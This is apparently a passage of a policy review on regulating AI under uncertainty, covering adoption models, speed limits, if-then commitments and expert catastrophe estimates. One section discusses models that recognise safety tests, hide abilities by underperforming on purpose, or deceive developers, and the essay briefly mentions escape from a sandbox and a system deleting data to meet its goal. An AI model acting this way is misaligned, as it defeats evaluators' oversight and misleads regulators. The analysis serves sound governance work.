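| 2% | 7.8 | 43% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 10% |
| 8% | 1.2 | 2% |

If the chance of danger is above about 9%, deploying without an answer loses on average. Regulators who rely on option value therefore still need at least a rough probability. Option value also depends on how much value is lost by waiting. If a gain one period later were worth only half as much, the regulator in the 5% case would need a 90% chance of learning the truth to justify waiting.

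If people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, waiting is worth 4.05, which is 0.45 less than deploying now. A small trial may be much better than either. If the regulator deploys a tenth of the technology, learns the truth from it and deploys the rest a period later if it is safe, the plan is worth about 8.1. This assumes that a trial a tenth of the size can do only a tenth of the harm. If the trial could cause the full loss of 100, the plan would be worth only about 3.6, and deploying everything at once would be better. The size of a trial limits the harm when a diagnostic tool is tested in one hospital, but not when the weights of a model that can design pathogens are released, because a single copy may be enough to cause the harm.

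Delay also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a government holds up an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody can go back and use the oil in those years. A patient who dies waiting for a drug is a more serious case. Rules can also be hard to undo, as Finkelstein warned, because engineers design systems around them.

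Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so it can support either early action or delay. Sunstein uses it to argue for early action on climate change, which he summarises as "act, then learn", because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. But he also cites a finding by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that postponing emissions cuts for ten years would cost very little. Regulators therefore have to find out which choice is easier to reverse.

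### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists who apply these ideas to AI disagree about how society will learn about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it learns by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of striking in each period until it strikes. It then damages every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

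A planner should let a sector switch when

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × loss

where μ is the current probability that there will be a disaster, λ is its hazard rate if so, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the loss is what society suffers if the sector is stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. The planner should therefore start with the sectors where the technology can do least harm and admit the others as confidence grows.

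In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The probability of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

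In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. The result holds only when the harms exceed what the technology produces. When the harms are smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

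Firms will adopt a new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first, because the most harmful uses can be profitable. For example, AI disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but good business for a social media platform, as Acemoglu and Lensman point out. A single tax on all uses would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

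Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that society may learn very little just by waiting. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so a society that hasn't adopted it at all learns nothing about its dangers.

Suppose the technology yields 10 in each period if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and society can withdraw it after the first period. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of danger, p, is below about 9%. With full adoption, society is certain to learn whether the technology is safe, and will continue only if it is. The total value is 10 − 110p from the first period plus 0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) from the second, which is positive for any p below about 16%. Between 9% and 16%, society should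 accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it will learn.

If society cannot withdraw the technology, the prospect of learning can lower or raise initial adoption, depending on how dangerous people think the technology is. At an 8% chance of danger, a society that could not learn would adopt it everywhere, because the average payoff is positive. Under Gans's equations, a society that can learn should start with about 58% of the economy, so that it can hold back the rest if the technology proves dangerous. At a 10% chance, a society that could not learn would adopt nothing, but one that can learn should start with about 44%.

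Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers find out about harms without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with having no chance to learn.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if adoption looks worthwhile on average, otherwise faster or unchanged |
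| Lab learning | No change | Slower if adoption looks worthwhile on average, otherwise no change |

Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs but can miss what happens when many people change their behaviour. A test might show that generative AI demotivates students by making assessment harder, but miss that it also gives them new ways to learn over several years. For effects like these, Gans makes a good case for allowing use and monitoring it closely.

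The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and describes these harms as "not unprecedented". Society can learn from a wave of misinformation and respond to it, but if it relies on learning by doing, it may discover that a model can help someone start a pandemic only after the pandemic has begun. Researchers can test for that ability before release, but a delay helps only if somebody does the research, and Gans rightly says that a government choosing delay should make sure that the learning takes place.

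Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach society about misuse, or might itself increase the risk. They also assume that a disaster is equally likely to come to light in any period, whatever people do. If only much more capable models could cause a disaster, twenty years without one while using weaker models would be far less reassuring than their calculation suggests.

### When developers know more than regulators

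Acemoglu and Lensman, and separately Gans, assume that the regulator has all the available information. In practice, developers usually learn about their technology first, and they may have reasons not to disclose what they learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do if it does not even know what developers can learn.

In their model, a developer decides how far to take a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and privately learns more about which it is as development proceeds. Nobody can undo the progress. The regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of the probability of harm, but at any given estimate the developer wants to go further than the regulator, perhaps because others would suffer much of the damage. The regulator sets a schedule of taxes or limits in advance, and judges each schedule by its worst-case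 result across all the ways the developer might learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. The developer pays the tax once to take part, and can then develop the technology freely up to the quota, where it must stop. The quota is the level of development that maximises the combined expected payoff of regulator and developer at the initial probability. The tax equals the developer's entire expected gain from developing up to the quota.

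Suppose that the next step in development pays 10 if the technology is safe and causes society a loss of 100 if it is not, but the developer would bear only 20 of that loss. The developer will continue if the chance of danger is below 33%, while society would want it to continue only below 9%. If the developer finds evidence that raises the chance to 40% and decides to stop, the regulator would agree. The rule should therefore leave the developer free to stop, and a fixed fee does so because the amount doesn't depend on how far development goes.

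A developer's decision to continue is much less informative. It shows only that the developer puts the danger below 33%, which could mean 5% or 30%. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second case "weak optimism": the developer is confident enough to continue, but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. The quota protects against this. They show that without it, the regulator's loss can be unlimited in some cases, even if the developer is risk-averse.

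In the worst case, bad news could arrive at any time, and each step that brings none makes the developer just confident enough to take another. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because people grow steadily more optimistic as time passes without a disaster.

A permanent quota would also hold back a technology that turned out to be safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore extend the result to a regulator that learns. The best quota then rises or falls with the regulator's own beliefs, which gives governments a reason to employ people who can assess the technology themselves.

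In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning by waiting as well as by doing. A firm chooses how far to scale up its technology in each period and cannot scale it back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains disproportionately from success or bears too little of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm will learn or what it wants.

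The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes over time. The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may expand at that pace or more slowly, and pays no tax either way.

Their first theorem is that no other rule gives the regulator a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. The intuition is that a firm going slower than the limit probably knows something bad about the technology, or wants to keep its options open in case bad news arrives. Since the firm is keener on the technology than society is, society also gains from its caution.

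Their second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its own rule. Among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. If a different rule charged firms less for going right up to the limit, the regulator would later want to remove that incentive so that firms with bad news would stop sooner. Firms that expected this change might change their behaviour to influence it. Under the speed limit, they have only new evidence to anticipate.

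These results are strong but rest on demanding assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe and cap the technology's scale. For AI, the 2024 paper suggests measuring scale by the computation used in training, but better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same computation, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models. Each theoretical model also has only one firm, but a national cap would not bind rivals abroad.

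The regulator also needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo plan for the worst case in what the firm might learn, but they weight the danger by its probability. A regulator that knows only that this probability is between 1% and 10% still has to choose a figure before it can set the cap. The theorems are therefore more useful for deciding what kind of rule to write than how strict to make it.

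Koh and Sanguanmoo are unsure whether AI needs a limit yet. They judge a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models to have been premature, because people have since learned a lot from more powerful systems without significant harm. That is reasonable evidence about the models developers have released, but weaker evidence about more capable ones, because their 2024 paper describes a growing record without disasters as the worst case.

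### Deciding in advance what evidence will count

Some AI developers have adopted a simpler kind of adaptive rule. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has a certain dangerous ability, then certain safeguards must be in place". For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help from it, and would delay the model if the safeguards were not ready.

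This approach has an advantage when people disagree about probabilities. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away can accept the commitment because it should impose little burden until then, while someone who expects the ability next year gets a safeguard in time. They need to agree only on what would be dangerous and how to test for it. But a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment, and it will be most tempted to do so when a safeguard would delay a valuable product. Governments can prevent this by writing the thresholds into law.

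Regulatory sandboxes let companies test new products on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators were the first to use them, and Koh and Sanguanmoo report that more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of financial technology sandbox by 2020. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, treats a sandbox as an amber light between permission and prohibition. By limiting how long a trial lasts and how many people it affects, the regulator reduces the harm from wrongly permitting something dangerous, and can therefore let the trial run and learn from it.

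A sandbox is a small trial like the one in the earlier example, and has the same weakness. It is a good way to learn whether an AI system gives bad financial advice, because the trial can harm only a limited number of customers. It offers much less protection if one user could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, or if the system might escape the sandbox.

Official AI rules often allow for revision without specifying what would prompt it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared four frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All included some way to make changes, but none specified what information should trigger them. For instance, it was unclear what evidence would lead the EU to add a system to its list of high-risk uses or remove one. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody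 can write a detailed rule for every contingency. For a few catastrophic abilities, though, a vague trigger is likely to cause a long argument just when a government most needs to act.

### How much evidence to demand

The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is partly about who should bear the consequences of ignorance. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers who look for flaws.

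Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but warn against requiring too much of it before regulating. They argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study and suits companies that would rather not be regulated. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to do it.

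The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both recommend rules that produce information. In the worked example, such rules raise q, the chance of learning the truth. At a 5% chance of danger, raising q from 5% to 50% increases the value of waiting from about 4.3 to 6.3 and changes the best decision from deploying to waiting. Disclosure rules and accident reporting systems are also easy to repeal if they prove useless. These measures are the least controversial answer to the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

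They do not settle what to do while the evidence is still coming in. In the meantime, a government is choosing to allow deployment if it restricts nothing, and to wait if it restricts everything. Casper and his co-authors are right that a demand for proof is not neutral between these choices. But their historical examples come from industries whose products turned out to be harmful, so the examples show how companies can abuse the demand for evidence, not how often that demand is mistaken.

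### Whether warnings arrive in time and can be read

An adaptive rule protects people only if a warning comes early enough to act on. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which border closures and lockdowns work best at the beginning, when governments know least. By the time governments have good information, the disease may have spread too far for these measures to help, so the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves.

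New AI abilities can appear suddenly, so regulators may get little warning. Kolt and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for "several years at least". Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25%. If a dangerous ability improved as abruptly and spread within six months of the first clear test result, a law that took two years to pass would come too late. A rule that already specified the response to that result could take effect within days, which is a strong reason to write such rules before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

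Regulators must also be able to trust the tests. During safety tests, advanced AI models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Researchers can notice this when a model writes out its reasoning, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Such a remark does not show that the model behaves better because it has detected a possible test, but a model that did so would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. Those results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a regulator starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, a pass reduces the chance to about 2%. If deploying a safe model is worth 10 and deploying a dangerous one is worth −100, the expected value of deployment is then about 7. If dangerous models can detect the test and it catches only 20% of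 them, a pass reduces the chance only to about 17%, and the expected value is about −8. A regulator who believed the test was still reliable would approve the model in both cases.

If-then commitments are more reliable for misuse than for loss of control, because dangerous abilities are easier to test for than disobedience. If a model gives correct instructions when researchers test whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, it has shown that it can. A model could hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, but developers have other ways to look for it, such as training the model further on the task. It is harder to find out whether a model would disobey its developers when it thought nobody was watching, because testing the model involves watching it.

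Evidence of bad behaviour is useful even when good behaviour proves little. If a model tries to deceive its developers despite suspecting that it is being tested, they have learned something important. A rule can therefore treat a failed test as sufficient reason to restrict a model without treating a pass as sufficient reason to release it.

Rules also need to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. If a rule requires safeguards only after a test has demonstrated a danger, a model with unclear results can be released without them. Some developers did the opposite in 2025, adding safeguards after inconclusive tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons. The burden is acceptable when the safeguard is a filter on a few dangerous topics. But if the only adequate safeguard were to withhold the model, this approach would block more and more safe models as tests became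 harder to interpret.

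## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can guide policy

Regulators who rely on option value, or who cap a technology's scale and adjust the cap later, need at least a rough probability that the technology is dangerous. For AI, researchers have mostly tried to estimate this probability by asking experts.

### What experts estimate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was an early and unusually thorough attempt to estimate such probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including specialists in AI or other dangers and "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions. From June to October they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. A correct forecast of extinction could not be rewarded after the event, so on the long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say.

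The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Among the experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

Later results have not shown which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions settled by mid-2025.

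A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers produced higher figures. On one question, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, so Tokson's statement that most experts did so is true only at the top of that range. The answers depend even more on who is asked. When the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

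Two newer studies used expert panels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

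| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The experts estimated that, without new precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with dangerous capabilities the highest at 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely, but the categories overlap, so one disaster could count under several.

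These figures are hard to reconcile with the monthly panel's. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. These imply a probability of roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for one category alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths and the panel's was 50. Part of the gap may come from the intangible harms, and from reporting averages instead of medians, since a few very worried people can raise an average. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

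Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the number. The article also restates it as a risk "by 2030", a shorter period than he gave. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A regulator cannot average these estimates, because their time limits and conditions differ.

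### Whether the estimates have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic, and reject each one.

Insurers justify their estimates with a reference class, a group of similar past cases. They can predict a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that AI differs from other forecasting problems in degree, not in kind. Before 2015, for example, no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with other broken agreements.

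A good theory can allow people to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and politics.

Even a large body of data may not help if the catastrophe lies far outside it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a power law that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extends it to human extinction, and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously, because it extrapolates seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight downward curve in the line would make it a thousand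 times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that without a reference class or a theory, forecasters are reporting "feelings dressed up as numbers". An experiment that titotal describes supports this claim, at least for estimates by the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million.

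Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people cannot tell from a forecaster's good record on other questions whether he exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point.

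The logarithmic score rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the second forecaster never gives a probability below ε, the first has an average advantage of about ε²/4 per forecast, or 0.000025 when ε is 0.01. Luck affects scores far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

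This calculation makes the problem look worse than it is, because the two forecasters answer different questions and much of the luck comes from which questions each one gets. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and is right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the true chance of each event is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen.

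Forecasting tournaments could expose people who exaggerate the probability of rare events, if they included enough questions about such events. But the lack of a reference class is the stronger objection, because someone who is good at predicting rare storms or bank failures may still be bad at predicting the effects of superintelligent AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score for forecasts also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range. This last argument is weak because, as they acknowledge in a note, the score rewards people for reporting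 the average of their range, which is also the figure that cost-benefit analysis needs.

### What the estimates can still do

Tokson replies that experts do use evidence, by looking for precedents for each step towards extinction. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it instead, because that was quicker. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

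These precedents show that each step is possible, but they give little evidence of how likely it is. If an estimate multiplies the probabilities of three steps, and each could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the result could range from 0.8% to 51%. The steps may also depend on one another. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low, most likely because it treated the stages as independent.

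Other defenders of forecasting value numbers mainly because they are clearer than words. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. One reader could take that to mean 1% and another 40%. Numbers also let people check whether someone's views are consistent. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they give a 1% chance. The chance of extinction must then already be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. Numbers can still mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom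 at only 15%.

Forecasts of unusual events can be informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. The invasion began on February 24. But those forecasters were getting new evidence every week and soon found out whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for similar reasons, and Narayanan co-wrote the monthly panel's first paper. Regulators could use such forecasts to watch for warning signs, such as a first serious AI-enabled attack, without relying on anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

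A stronger objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that a government has to justify limiting people's freedom, but that puts the burden of proof on supporters of restriction without showing that the danger is small. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader sensibly adds that policies should also do well if the risk is high.

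### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

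Lohn proposes describing an expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as

p = C/(C + N)

Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% may then mean very different things.

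| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

The expert in the top row claims to understand the danger as well as a gambler understands a fair die. More research would not change that expert's estimate, so a policymaker has no reason to wait for it. The expert in the bottom row has almost no evidence either way, so research might change the estimate completely. Keeping options open is therefore more valuable in that case.

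The triplets can also show what people disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. Lohn gives the two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe as 25% and 0.1% respectively. Both groups could hold the same belief of 0.0005 in a catastrophe, if the concerned group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against one.

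However, these figures are sensitive to small changes in the inputs and to how ignorance is treated. The two 25% figures match only because Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out. If a policymaker divided the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability in the bottom row would be about 50%. If N in that row were 0.009 instead of 0.003, Lohn's formula would give 10%, although the expert would still be almost entirely ignorant. Combining experts' beliefs is also difficult. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% if they are ignorant about the rest, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the method, if they assign the rest to no catastrophe.

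Lohn acknowledges that these numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", but the paper's practical advice does not depend on them. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers do not settle what to do. A cautious regulator who acted on a plausibility of 99.7% would restrict almost anything, even if the number was high only because nobody had studied the danger.

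### How much precision a decision needs

Regulators may not need a precise probability. Breakeven analysis asks how much a rule would have to reduce the danger to be worth its cost:

required fall in probability = cost of the rule / loss from the catastrophe

A rule that costs $100 billion and guards against a $100 trillion loss pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage point. At $10 million per life, $100 trillion corresponds to 10 million deaths, far fewer than extinction would cause. Phillips-Robins quotes the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for extinction. With that figure, the rule would need to lower the probability by about 0.017 percentage points.

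The formula does not include the initial probability, but a rule cannot remove more risk than there is. The table shows what share of the risk a rule would have to remove, using the $100 trillion loss and treating four of the estimates above as the probability of that loss.

| Initial probability | Rule costing $100 billion | Rule costing $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics) | 100% | 5% |
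| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 26% | 1.3% |
| 3% (AI experts in 2022) | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 25% (concerned group) | 0.4% | 0.02% |

The sceptics should support the expensive rule only if it removed the danger entirely, but all four groups could support the cheap one if they thought it would remove a twentieth of the risk.

Breakeven analysis fails when nobody knows how much a rule would change the probability of catastrophe. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses similar reasoning to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on whether they could achieve that reduction. Regulators can likewise calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the probability to justify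 its cost, but the calculation gives them no reason to believe that it would.

A rule might increase the danger, for example by moving AI development to less careful companies. Suppose the $100 billion rule is equally likely to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points or to raise it by 0.1. On average it lowers the probability by 0.1 points, so it just breaks even. If the possible increase is 0.2 points instead, the average reduction is only 0.05 points and the rule is not worth having. Better estimates of the danger without the rule would not help to choose between these cases.

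Most published forecasts include little about such effects. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the probability of a collision would be close to zero, but deflection would still be necessary. Estimates for AI likewise include guesses about what companies and governments will do. Williams explicitly assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown in giving an estimate of 70%, but many other forecasters do not state their assumptions.

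The monthly panel comes closer to what regulators need, because its experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. If a rule could turn the rapid scenario into the slow one, and the whole difference were due to speed, even a 1 in 80 chance of success would lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points. But the scenarios may differ in other ways, and slowing AI that much could cost far more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues asked directly about precautions, and found that "pragmatic mitigations" reduced the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five. This estimate is more relevant to regulators, though it is still expert opinion about a whole package of measures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of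 the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests they expect it to help, but doesn't show by how much.

Regulators can sometimes measure part of a rule's effect. Suppose trials showed that a safeguard stopped 30% of novices who sought help with a biological weapon. If attackers could not get around it and misuse by novices were the whole danger, the $100 billion rule would be worth its cost even on the superforecasters' estimate. If novices accounted for only half of the danger, the safeguard would remove 15% of it, and the rule would be worth its cost on the AI experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. Such a trial is much harder to run for a rule meant to prevent loss of control.

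### How agencies could analyse unquantified catastrophes

US agencies have had little official guidance on risks to which they cannot assign probabilities. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, covered them briefly. Agencies could present several plausible scenarios, with any information about which was most likely, and were to consider doing more research before making a rule. Farber (2022) complains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that the circular did not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

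Farber recommends several methods, including the weighted average of best and worst cases behind the α-precautionary principle. Another is robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed. Analysts run a computer model with hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them, and identify the conditions in which each policy fails. They redesign the policies to deal with those failures and repeat the process. Insurers also use scenarios when they lack data on a disaster.

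The breakeven table is a small version of this exercise. If both rules removed 5% of the risk, the $5 billion rule would at least break even on all four estimates, while the $100 billion rule would do so on only two. An agency could therefore recommend the cheaper rule without deciding whose estimate was right. The method still depends on which assumptions the analysts include. If they added a case in which the cheaper rule had no effect, the rule would not break even there, whatever the initial probability.

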